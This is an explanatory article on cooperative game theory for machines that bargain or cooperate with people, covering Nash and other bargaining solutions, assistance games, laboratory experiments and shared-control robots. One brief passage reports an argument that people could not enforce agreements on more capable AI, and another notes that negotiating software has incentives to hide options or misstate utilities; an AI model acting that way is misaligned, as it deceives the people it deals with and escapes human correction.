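# Cooperative game theory in the design of machines that cooperate with people

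## What cooperative game theory offers a machine that works with people

Cooperative game theory, a branch of mathematics and economics, studies which agreements a group of parties could make and how they should divide what an agreement produces. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). AI researchers use it to work out what a machine should aim for when it deals with people whose interests only partly match the interests it serves.

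Suppose Ana is selling a second-hand bicycle and won't take less than $100. A software agent is shopping for Ben, who would pay up to $160. Any price between those limits would leave both Ana and Ben better off than no sale, but Ana wants $155, while the agent's target is $105. Ana could also deliver the bicycle, which would cost her $10 in time and petrol and save Ben $25.

### The basic terms

If the talks fail, Ana keeps her bicycle and Ben keeps his money. This is the disagreement point, or fallback, and both sides measure their gains from it. At $130 without delivery, Ana and Ben each gain $30. At $145 with delivery, Ana gains $35 and Ben gains $40, so both do better. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, so the $130 deal is not efficient. Every efficient deal here includes delivery, but the price can still vary, because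 with delivery both sides gain at any price between $110 and $185.

Dollars are a stand-in for utility, which is what the theory measures. Utility is a number for how much a party wants an outcome, and it also reflects how the party ranks gambles. Suppose Ana likes a sure gain of $30 exactly as much as a 60 per cent chance of gaining $60. If no deal counts as 0 and a $60 gain counts as 1, her utility for the $30 is 0.6, and the second $30 adds only 0.4. A dollar that Ben gives up is worth more or less to Ana depending on how much she already has. Many models ignore this and assume transferable utility, meaning that the parties can pass gains between them one for one. The assumption is convenient for small sums of money but works poorly for things like safety or time with one's children. It is also optional, and Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called it unnecessarily restrictive,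 since a modeller who wants side payments can write them into the game as moves.

The feasible set is every combination of utilities that the parties could reach by agreeing. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) defines a two-person bargaining problem as a set *S* of points in the plane and a point *s* inside it. Each point of *S* gives the two parties' utilities under some feasible agreement, and *s* gives their utilities if they don't agree. Roth requires *S* to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The parties can always arrange this by tossing a weighted coin to choose between two deals.

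A win-win agreement is any point of *S* that gives both parties more than *s* does. Usually there are many such points, and restricting the choice to efficient ones does not single one out. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) gives a simple example in which two agents can cooperate at either of two places, one of which favours the first agent and the other the second. Both agents do better under either plan than they would alone, but each prefers a different plan. An instruction to "cooperate" is therefore an incomplete design specification. Baumann (2022) makes the same point in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* about research on learning agents, where it is often unclear what cooperating would mean until someone has said how to share the surplus.

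John Nash posed this choice as a mathematical problem in 1950. In *The Bargaining Problem*, a "solution" determines how much satisfaction each person should expect from the situation. Nash assumed that the two people are highly rational and that each can accurately compare his own desires for various things. A rule that picks one agreement for any feasible set and disagreement point is now called a bargaining solution, and there are several competing rules.

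### Binding agreements, and what the theory takes for granted

In non-cooperative game theory, each player chooses a strategy alone. The central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise.

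The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how far cooperative and noncooperative game theory can diverge. In the version in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. Whatever the other player does, a player gets half a point more by defecting, so the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, which leaves both with 0. In the cooperative analysis, the players can sign a binding agreement to cooperate and get 1 each, and mutual defection is the outcome only if they fail to agree.

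In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash calls games "cooperative" because the two individuals can discuss the situation and agree on a joint plan, and because the theory assumes that the agreement is enforceable. In his 1951 paper, an umpire enforces such agreements. The term does not imply that the players are friendly.

The theory assumes two things that a designer has to build. One is enforcement. A court or an online marketplace can hold Ana and Ben to their deal, but most dealings between people and machines have no such enforcer. Dafoe and colleagues describe a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. The car beside it would make room if the first car could commit to moving on rather than staying in the lane, but no one is there to enforce that commitment.

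Cooperative game theory also leaves out how the parties reach an agreement. The agent does not know that Ana would accept $100, and Ana has good reason not to mention it. In a RAND Corporation paper with the same title as the one above, Nash (1950) described two ways of deriving a solution. One starts from axioms about the properties the solution should have, and the other models the negotiation itself, move by move, as a non-cooperative game. The second way accounts for the process, but a realistic model of people making offers and signing contracts can have a great many equilibria, and the modeller then again needs some principle for choosing one.

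### Three positions a machine can take

How much of this applies to a given machine depends on where the machine stands in the bargain.

A machine that works with people may have payoffs of its own. These need not be desires in any deep sense. A warehouse robot has payoffs if its owner scores it on parcels moved while it shares an aisle with a human worker. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a case in which people and an AI divide the product of a partnership. People come out ahead of their baseline only if their share exceeds a certain minimum, and the AI prefers the deal to no agreement only if the human share stays under a certain maximum. Mutual gain is impossible unless the minimum lies below the maximum. Enforcement is a particular worry with machines that have their own payoffs. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject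 and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that growing autonomy turns the relation between people and AI into a non-cooperative game, and that people could no longer enforce an equilibrium on systems more capable than themselves. If that is right, agreements would have no enforcer in the case where the stakes are highest.

A machine may instead represent one principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, as the shopping agent represents Ben. The payoffs that count are then Ben's and Ana's, and the designer has two separate jobs. One is to make the agent faithful to Ben, which Dafoe and colleagues call "vertical", and the other is to get Ben and Ana to a good agreement, which they call "horizontal". *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists supply contracts, the allocation of wireless spectrum and legal disputes among the places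 where AI agents increasingly act as intermediaries. Axioms of fairness do not explain why Ben should want an agent that stops at a fair price when it could get a lower one. A reason has to come from the circumstances, such as the risk that Ana will walk away or a possible marketplace requirement that both sides' agents follow the same rule.

The machine may instead be an arbiter with no stake in the outcome, such as marketplace software that proposes a price to both Ana and Ben. Cooperative theory fits this role most easily, because the arbiter's whole task is to pick a point from the feasible set. If the marketplace holds the money until the bicycle arrives, it also enforces the agreement. But the arbiter doesn't know the two people's utilities, and both have reason to misstate them. With thousands of people instead of two, the task begins to overlap with social choice, the study of procedures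 that turn many people's preferences into one decision.

### When there is nothing to bargain over

Much AI safety research starts with a case whose setup rules out bargaining. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human and a robot who act in the same world and receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter θ, representing what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it and learns from what the human does. Researchers now often call models of this type "assistance games."

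Because the human and the robot have identical rewards, every point of the feasible set lies on one straight line, along which both utilities rise together. The same point is best for both players, and it is the only efficient one. The robot has no reason to bargain for a larger share, because it has no payoff separate from the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot does not acquire the human's tastes. If it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch coffee for the owner rather than want coffee itself.

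The remaining problem is one of information. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items in any mix; the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples, and the robot starts by treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot interprets this as the choice of someone acting alone, it concludes only that θ is below one half, estimates it at 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot interprets this as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to teach the robot something worth about 4. Hadfield-Menell and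 colleagues prove that, in general, acting as if the robot were not there is not part of the best joint plan.

They also show that the robot can act optimally using the current state and its beliefs about θ, without keeping the whole history. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human already knows θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. They also relaxed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. They could then solve larger problems, in which the human still taught the robot and the robot still interpreted the teaching correctly.

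This approach depends on the single shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend it by contrasting artificial agents with the employees studied in economics. They argue that an employee has desires of his own, whereas an artificial agent has whatever objective its makers give it, so any misalignment arises because the makers don't know the right objective. This account is reasonable for one person and one robot, but it is incomplete once a second person has something at stake. Ben's agent may understand Ben perfectly and still have to settle a price with Ana. The 2016 paper mentions a robot that serves several people with competing objectives as an interesting extension.

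### Where the proposal comes from

Dafoe and colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 to propose a field of research on helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. They argue that when one machine is successfully aligned with one person, the two have entirely shared interests, which is an edge case among cooperation problems. They think alignment research therefore gives too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

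Dafoe and colleagues had some evidence that machine-learning research was neglecting games in which the players have at least some interest in common. Such games make up the overwhelming majority of the 144 types in a standard classification of the simplest games, those with two players and two moves each. In a count of citations, they found that around 10 to 15 per cent of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, such as chess and two-player poker, compared with 2 per cent in economics. These numbers are rough because they sorted the papers by keyword. They credit Sarit Kraus with arguing for the study of mixed motives as early as 1997.

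In 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* comment, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*. They observed that self-driving cars still had only basic skill in coordinating with other cars and with pedestrians. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021), they also thought it unlikely that cooperative intelligence would emerge as a by-product of other AI research. The behaviour of the language models built since then is a better test of that prediction than anything available in 2021.

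The agenda is broader than cooperative game theory. Its four headings are understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and most of its worked examples are non-cooperative games in which something goes wrong. Bargaining solutions could give such a programme a target, but the agenda does not claim that they make up the whole programme.

### Two other places to start

A designer could leave out binding agreements and have the machine learn strategies that are in equilibrium with what people do. Nobody gains by departing from an equilibrium alone, so it needs no outside enforcement. The University of Sussex's *How game theory can bring humans and robots closer together* (2019) describes a robot that builds on this idea, combining Nash equilibrium with adaptive control to anticipate its user's movements and assist them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cooperative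 Artificial Intelligence* reports that learning algorithms can establish and sustain cooperation with people in various economic games.

The difficulty is that games tend to have several equilibria, just as they tend to have several win-win deals. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each would rather the other swerved. There are two equilibria, in each of which one driver swerves and the other does not, and the concept of equilibrium gives no reason to prefer either. Machines that learn by interacting with each other may also settle on habits that people do not share. Dafoe and colleagues cite self-driving cars that did well with other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers who inch forward at junctions. Communication also seems to matter more to people than to robots. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues,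 2020) reports that pairs of people and pairs of robots playing a resource-sharing game typically found an efficient but risky solution when they could communicate. Pairs of robots often found it even without communicating.

The remaining alternative is to copy how people reason about each other, either by training on human behaviour or by building in a model of human thought. People often settle small conflicts without computing a feasible set, and they will at least be able to understand a machine that shares their habits. The approach also combines well with assistance games, which *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) solves with cognitive models of the human player. There is even some evidence that calculation reduces cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues point to experiments in which people contributed more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly.

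But human negotiators are an imperfect model. *Differentiable Normative Guidance* notes that they anchor on the first offer, weigh losses too heavily and accept early deals when better ones are still available. It reports that widely used generative methods came close to zero efficiency on CaSiNo, a standard collection of human negotiation dialogues. The paper is promoting a competing method, so its choice of baselines deserves some caution. Even without that result, there is reason to worry about learning from human negotiations. A machine trained on thousands of bicycle sales in which nobody thought to mention delivery will learn to leave it out. The training data won't show that those sales could have been better, so someone has to compare them with the other deals that were feasible.

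## How bargaining solutions choose among win-win agreements

For Ana and Ben, three of the best-known bargaining solutions give the same answer. Delivery raises their total gain to $75, and a price of $147.50 gives each of them half. *The Bargaining Problem* derives this equal split for any two people who can pay each other and whose utility rises linearly with money. When the parties can't transfer gains one for one, the solutions differ and a designer has to choose among them.

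Suppose a customer is negotiating a service contract with software that acts for a firm. Three contracts are available, with utilities of (0, 4), (6, 3) and (10, 0), where the customer's utility comes first. Having no contract gives (0, 0). The two sides can also agree to a lottery over these outcomes, so the feasible set is the quadrilateral with these four points as corners. Let *u* be the customer's gain and *v* the firm's. The efficient agreements lie on two line segments, *v* = 4 − *u*/6 from (0, 4) to (6, 3) and *v* = 7.5 − 0.75*u* from (6, 3) to (10, 0).

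### Nash: the largest product

The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point. With utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ and fallbacks *d*₁ and *d*₂, the product is (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂). In the example both fallbacks are zero, so the product is *uv*. On the first line it equals *u*(4 − *u*/6), which rises up to *u* = 6. On the second it equals *u*(7.5 − 0.75*u*), which peaks at *u* = 5 and so falls from 6 to 10. The maximum is therefore at the corner (6, 3), where the product is 18.

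Nash did not begin with the product. He began with four axioms:

- Efficiency: the agreement is Pareto-efficient.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility numbers does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the rule did not pick does not change its pick.

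The example shows why these axioms lead to the contract with the largest product. Scale invariance allows us to divide the customer's utilities by 6 and the firm's by 3, which turns the contract (6, 3) into (1, 1) and the other two into (0, 1.33) and (1.67, 0). No point in the rescaled set has coordinates that sum to more than 2. If one did, a small step towards it from (1, 1) would stay inside the set, because the set is convex, and would raise the product above 1, which is already the largest product in the set. The set therefore fits inside a square that has one side on the line *u* + *v* = 2 and is symmetric between the two parties. In that square, symmetry requires equal gains, and efficiency requires the largest equal gains, which are (1, 1). The smaller rescaled set also contains (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives makes that point its solution too. Undoing the rescaling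 gives (6, 3). The same steps work for any convex feasible set.

A designer who uses the Nash bargaining solution never has to decide whether a unit of utility matters more to the customer or to the firm. Under this rule, a small change is an improvement only if one side's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small objects without money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but the units are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean that Bill did better.

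The designer does commit to symmetry. *The Bargaining Problem* interprets that axiom as equal bargaining skill, an assumption that is doubtful when a customer with ten minutes to spare bargains with a program. A designer who wants symmetry in that case has to defend it on grounds of fairness.

Critics have attacked independence of irrelevant alternatives more than any other axiom. Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, explain why with an example of two diners who must order the same dish to get a club discount. One prefers steak and the other roast beef, and they settle on steak. Then the waiter mentions shrimp. The steak lover likes shrimp least, while the other diner likes it best and steak least. Nobody expects them to order shrimp, but roast beef now looks like the natural compromise.

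### Kalai–Smorodinsky: equal shares of the best hope

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced that axiom with a different one, kept the other three, and proved that again only one rule satisfies all four. A party's best hope is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than the fallback. The rule picks the efficient agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of their best hopes.

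In the example the best hopes are 10 for the customer and 4 for the firm, so the firm's gain must be 0.4 times the customer's. Setting 0.4*u* equal to 7.5 − 0.75*u* gives *u* = 7.5/1.15, or about 6.52, and *v* is about 2.61. Each side gets 65 per cent of its best hope and gives up 35 per cent. One argument for the rule is that it equalises both proportional gains and proportional sacrifices, whatever units each side's gains are measured in.

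The new axiom is monotonicity. Suppose new contracts become available that don't change the highest utility the customer could get. At some levels of customer utility, the firm can now get more than before, and at every other level it can still get as much as before. Monotonicity requires that the firm not end up worse off.

A designer who chooses this rule lets agreements that nobody will sign influence the outcome. The customer's claim rests partly on the contract worth (10, 0), which gives the firm no reason to sign. The machine also needs a good estimate of both extremes, and each side has a motive to exaggerate its own.

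### Equal gains and the largest total

Kalai (1977) introduced the egalitarian solution into bargaining theory in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. This solution makes both gains equal and as large as possible, which is equivalent to maximising the smaller gain. The economist Rachmilevitch describes it as the point where the efficient frontier crosses the 45-degree line on a graph of the two gains. Here *u* = 4 − *u*/6, so both sides get 24/7, or about 3.43.

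The egalitarian rule gives up the axiom of scale invariance. Equal gains mean something only if one unit of the customer's utility is comparable with one unit of the firm's, so the designer has to supply the exchange rate, and a different choice of units would produce a different contract. The rule can also block a large gain for one side to prevent a small loss for the other. Moving from (3.43, 3.43) to (6, 3) would give the customer 2.57 more and the firm only 0.43 less, but the rule forbids it. In some problems the rule also fails the efficiency axiom. If the firm could get at most 2, for example, the rule would choose (2, 2) even if (6, 2) were available.

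The utilitarian rule maximises the sum *u* + *v*. The three contracts have totals of 4, 9 and 10, so it picks (10, 0). This rule also lacks scale invariance, for the same reason, and it ignores the disagreement point. In the example the firm gains nothing over having no contract, so the outcome isn't a win-win agreement. In other problems the rule can leave a party below its fallback unless the designer adds a floor. For Ana and Ben it would require delivery but leave the price undetermined, because every price gives the same total. The rule is easier to defend when the same parties deal with each other often and the losses fall sometimes on one and sometimes on the other.

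The customer does best under the utilitarian rule and the firm under the egalitarian one, so the two sides have reason to favour different rules.

### When the options change

The axioms are easier to judge by how the outcome changes when somebody adds or removes a contract. In the table, the middle column shows the outcome after the firm withdraws every agreement worth more than 6 to the customer. The last column shows the outcome after somebody adds a contract worth (8, 2.5) to the original three.

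| Rule | Original contracts | Nothing above 6 for the customer | New contract (8, 2.5) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (6, 3) | (8, 2.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.52, 2.61) | (4.80, 3.20) | (6.92, 2.77) |
| Egalitarian | (3.43, 3.43) | (3.43, 3.43) | (3.43, 3.43) |
| Utilitarian | (10, 0) | (6, 3) | (8, 2.5) |

Under the Nash solution, the new contract leaves the firm half a unit worse off, even though it only adds an option. Software working for the firm would therefore have a reason not to mention it. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both sides gain from the new contract, so that reason disappears. But the firm also gains by withdrawing generous offers, and the customer drops from 6.52 to 4.80 even though the withdrawn contracts would not have been chosen anyway. Withdrawing them changes nothing under the Nash solution. Under the utilitarian rule, the firm has a reason to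 withdraw generous offers and the customer has a reason to keep quiet about the new contract.

Only the egalitarian rule is safe against both moves, because under it neither side can lose when the feasible set grows, whatever the new agreements are. This is a serious argument for the rule when a machine has to rely on the parties to bring their options forward, but the rule requires comparing the two sides' utilities.

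### Alternating offers

None of these rules describes haggling. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division. The other either accepts it or refuses and makes a proposal in the next round, and this can go on forever. A share is worth less the later the players agree. In one version, the pie is worth *δ* times as much after each round, where *δ*, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

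Any division can be a Nash equilibrium of this game, because a player can threaten to refuse everything below some demand. Rubinstein therefore looked for perfect equilibria, in which nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out. Suppose the proposer always keeps a share *x*. The responder could refuse, become the proposer and get *x* one round later, which is worth *δx* now. The proposer has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so 1 − *x* = *δx*, and *x* = 1/(1 + *δ*). The proposer keeps two thirds of the pie when the discount factor *δ* is 0.5, and 50.25 per cent when it is 0.99. The responder accepts at once in both cases.

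The same reasoning works for the service contract. In equilibrium, each side offers the other *δ* times what the other would get by making its own proposal. When *δ* is 0.9, the customer proposes (6.34, 2.74) and the firm proposes (5.71, 3.05). Both proposals have the same product, 17.4. The products are always equal because going from the customer's proposal to the firm's multiplies *u* by *δ* and divides *v* by *δ*. The two proposals sit on either side of the point with the largest product, and they move closer to it as *δ* approaches 1. When *δ* is 0.99, they are (6.03, 2.97) and (5.97, 3.00), and in the limit both become (6, 3), the Nash solution.

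The Nash solution predicts the agreement that two equally patient bargainers would reach by themselves if they could exchange offers quickly. This gives a designer a second reason to use it that doesn't depend on accepting its axioms.

People and software are unlikely to be equally patient, though. If their discount factors differ, the first proposer's share is (1 − *δ*₂)/(1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂), where *δ*₁ belongs to the proposer. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 who opens against a program with 0.99 gets about 9 per cent of the pie. As the delay between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches the one that maximises a weighted Nash product, with more weight on the more patient side. Rubinstein also proved that if each player instead loses a fixed amount per round, an opening player who loses less than the other gets the whole pie. Another round uses up a customer's lunch break but makes almost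 no difference to a program, so an owner who sets the program's patience is also choosing how to divide the gains.

Real bargainers do not calculate like this. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all influenced the outcome. Players changed their opening proposals in response to the agreement reached in the previous period. To explain the size of these changes, the researchers had to add a bias towards rejecting unfair offers.

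### What people choose in laboratories

Nydegger and Owen tested the axioms directly. They seated 60 male undergraduates face to face in 30 pairs and offered each pair money if the two could agree how to divide it. Ten pairs divided a dollar freely. Another ten divided a dollar, but the first player could take at most 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to the first player and 1 cent to the second. The table shows the predictions in cents, with money treated as utility.

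| Task | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian | What all ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free division of $1 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | any full division | 50 / 50 |
| First player gets at most 60 cents | 50 / 50 | 37.5 / 62.5 | 50 / 50 | any full division within the limit | 50 / 50 |
| 60 chips of unequal value | 60 / 30 | 60 / 30 | 40 / 40 | 120 / 0 | 40 / 40 |

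The 60-cent limit made no difference to any pair's agreement, which supports independence of irrelevant alternatives against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The results with chips were evidence against both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Any efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule gives each player 30 chips, because doubling the value of one player's chips only changes the units. The pairs instead gave 20 chips to the player whose chips were worth more and 40 to the other, so that both earned the same amount of money. Together they earned 80 cents, whereas an equal division of the chips would have earned them 90.

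Equal gains in money fit all 30 pairs, but this does not establish that people are egalitarian in general. The stakes were small, the players could see each other, and both knew exactly what the other would earn. A defender of Nash's solution could also object that the experiment treated money as utility without measuring what the players wanted.

In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) designed an experiment to address that reply. Their players bargained over lottery tickets. A player who got 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. If winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, that player's utility is 0.4, whatever the prize and however much the player dislikes risk. The experimenters could therefore change the prizes without changing the available utilities, and scale invariance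 predicts that the division of tickets will stay the same.

The players sat at separate computer terminals, exchanged typed messages and didn't know who their opponents were. Each played four games against different people. In two games both prizes were $1. In the other two, one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. In one game of each kind, one player could receive at most 60 per cent of the tickets. The Nash solution predicts an equal division of tickets in all four games. In the games with unequal prizes, the player with the smaller prize would need 75 per cent of the tickets for both players to have equal expected winnings.

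How players divided the tickets depended on whether they knew each other's prizes. Eleven pairs knew both prizes. With no limit, they divided the tickets equally when the prizes were equal, but when the prizes were unequal, the player with the small prize got on average 34.6 percentage points more of the tickets than the other player. This gap lies between the Nash prediction and equal money, and it varied widely among pairs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Among eight other pairs, in which each player knew only their own prize, the average gap was 2.5 points in the opposite direction, with a standard deviation below 5, which is close to the Nash prediction.

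The egalitarian rule, measured in money, describes behaviour badly when people can't see each other's money, and the Nash solution describes it badly when they can. But the people who couldn't see each other's money may simply have divided the tickets equally, because tickets were the only thing both could see. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) tested these explanations with a further experiment and found systematic violations of scale invariance under partial information too. That makes the simpler explanation more plausible and weakens the case for Nash as a description of behaviour. Other experimenters have found people taking an equal division even when it left one of them below the fallback, which breaks a requirement that the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all share.

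These results mean that a machine's use of any of the four rules cannot be justified on the grounds that people would have chosen it, though they do not refute the axioms as standards for a good agreement. Which division people regard as equal depends on which quantities they can see. A marketplace that displays both sides' profits should therefore produce different agreements from an otherwise identical one that hides them.

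### Software that aims for the Nash solution

A machine can compute a bargaining solution directly if it knows the feasible set and the disagreement point. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* tries to train a generative model to propose Nash-like divisions without a full map of the feasible set. This is a diffusion model, the type best known for generating images, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps until a proposal is left. Its inputs are each party's fallback, budget and priorities, and its output is a pair of utilities.

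Training on human agreements alone would teach the model to copy them, so the researchers add a guidance score and push the proposal towards a better score during the last part of the process. One term of the score rewards a larger Nash product, expressed as the sum of the logarithms of the two gains. Another penalises utilities below the fallback, and a third penalises leaving the region that the method assumes to be feasible. On artificial problems, the model reached 99 per cent of the best possible Nash product when guidance came late, but only 59 per cent when guidance was applied at every step.

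The researchers used 25,000 artificial problems and two collections of human negotiations, training the model on most of each and keeping a tenth for testing. In one collection, CaSiNo, people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In the other, Deal or No Deal, they divide books, hats and balls. The table gives the average Nash product as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Method | Artificial problems | CaSiNo | Deal or No Deal |
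|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without guidance | 24.3 | 5.6 | 67.5 |
| Unguided proposal, corrected once at the end | 50.6 | 5.9 | 65.7 |
| Guided model | 99.5 | 54.2 | 88.7 |

Every guided proposal gave both parties at least their fallback. Without guidance, 6 per cent of the proposals on the artificial problems gave at least one party less than its fallback.

These large improvements are weaker evidence for the method than they seem. The method assumes that the efficient frontier is always a quarter-circle of radius 1, but the service contract's frontier has a sharp corner at (6, 3). The model outputs utilities rather than items, so there may be no way to divide the firewood and water that produces the utilities it proposes. It also needs to know both fallbacks, and given those and the quarter-circle, an ordinary numerical solver can find the Nash solution exactly. The researchers also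 chose their guidance settings by comparing results on the test data, which usually makes a method look better than it is. Even so, the proposals for the campers reached only about half of the best product.

### Robots that share control with a person

When a person and a robot arm carry the same panel, the bargaining is over where the panel goes from one moment to the next. Engineers can model this as a differential game, in which the players act continuously and their forces move a shared object according to equations of motion. Each player has a cost that builds up over time, typically the object's squared distance from that player's target position plus the player's squared effort in pushing it. The Sussex robot mentioned earlier looks for a Nash equilibrium, with each side responding to the other. In a cooperative differential game, the controller instead looks for the pair of forces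 that minimises one weighted sum, *αJ*ₕ + (1 − *α*)*J*ᵣ, where *J*ₕ is the person's cost, *J*ᵣ is the robot's and *α* lies between 0 and 1.

If the person wants the panel at 0 centimetres and the robot's plan puts it at 10, the weighted sum, ignoring effort and motion, is smallest at 10(1 − *α*) centimetres. The panel goes to 5 when *α* is 0.5, and to 2, close to where the person wants it, when *α* is 0.8. Varying *α* from 0 to 1 traces out the efficient compromises, so the weight determines who leads. Engineers call the choice of weight role arbitration. A controller might raise *α* when the person pushes firmly and lower it when the panel is about to hit a wall.

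In bargaining theory, this is the weighted utilitarian rule. The person's discomfort and the robot's tracking error have no common unit, so the designer chooses *α* to set how much one counts relative to the other. The weighted sum doesn't depend on what would happen if the two stopped cooperating. A designer who wanted the Nash solution would first calculate each side's cost when the two push independently, then choose the *α* that gives the largest product of their cost reductions. When the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic, finding the joint plan for each *α* is a standard problem in control theory. The main difficulty is that the plan prescribes a force for both the person and the robot, but the controller can command only the robot's and has to keep correcting when the person pushes differently.

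## What a machine must know about people's preferences

In the service contract example, the utilities were given. A machine that deals with real people has to learn them, and some bargaining solutions need more information than others. People may also have reasons to mislead the machine.

### Utilities that rank gambles

A machine can most easily find out how someone ranks the options. The customer likes the (10, 0) contract best, then (6, 3), while (0, 4) is no better than having no contract. None of the four rules can work from this ranking alone. The 6 also means that the customer likes (6, 3) exactly as much as a 60 per cent chance of (10, 0) and a 40 per cent chance of no contract.

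Suppose another customer has the same ranking but likes the middle contract only as much as a 20 per cent chance of the best one. The middle contract then gives (2, 3), with a product of 6. A coin toss between the other two gives (5, 2), with a product of 10, so the Nash solution is now the coin toss. A machine has to ask about gambles or watch people take them to tell the two customers apart.

*Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, illustrates the problem using two people who each prefer more cake to less. Their rankings are identical, so a rule based on rankings could treat them differently only if they would fare differently without an agreement. Lloyd Shapley proved a more general result in 1969, which Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. When two parties bargain over a continuous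 range of agreements, a rule that depends on rankings alone must either give one chosen party everything it can get and leave the other at its fallback, or never reach agreement. Better rules based on rankings exist for a finite list of options, so a machine choosing from a short list may not need the gambles.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Now double all the firm's utilities, so that the contracts become (0, 8), (6, 6) and (10, 0).

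| Rule | Original numbers | Firm's numbers doubled | Same deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (6, 6) | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.52, 2.61) | (6.52, 5.22) | Yes |
| Egalitarian | (3.43, 3.43) | (6, 6) | No |
| Utilitarian | (10, 0) | (6, 6) | No |

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules now both choose the middle contract, originally written (6, 3). Before, the egalitarian rule chose a lottery that gave the firm its favourite contract 43 per cent of the time, and the utilitarian rule chose the customer's favourite.

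Doubling the firm's utility numbers would not change its preferences. It would still like the middle contract as much as a 75 per cent chance of its favourite, and it would make all the same choices, so a machine could not learn from those choices which set of numbers is correct. The exchange rate that the egalitarian and utilitarian rules require is therefore a judgement about how much the firm's gain matters relative to the customer's, which economists call an interpersonal comparison of utility. If the firm's original numbers were multiplied by seven, the utilitarian rule would choose the firm's favourite contract, while the egalitarian rule would give the customer 8.4. This gives the firm an incentive to exaggerate how much it cares under the utilitarian rule and to understate it under the egalitarian one.

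A designer who puts everyone on the same scale, with 0 for the fallback and 1 for a party's best hope, is still making a judgement, that everyone's best hope matters equally. A customer whose business depends on the contract would count no more than a firm that would barely notice losing it. On this scale the egalitarian rule becomes the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and the utilitarian rule selects the middle contract, with a total of 1.35 against 1 for each of the others.

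The Nash solution also cannot favour the party in greater need, because it does not compare one party's utility with another's. All four rules depend only on the utilities in a negotiation. Kıbrıs notes that two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point therefore get the same solution, however different they are in other ways, and that critics have objected to this. A designer who wants a machine to treat medicine differently from concert tickets has to build that difference into the utilities or add it as a separate constraint.

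### Risk aversion and the reason to hide it

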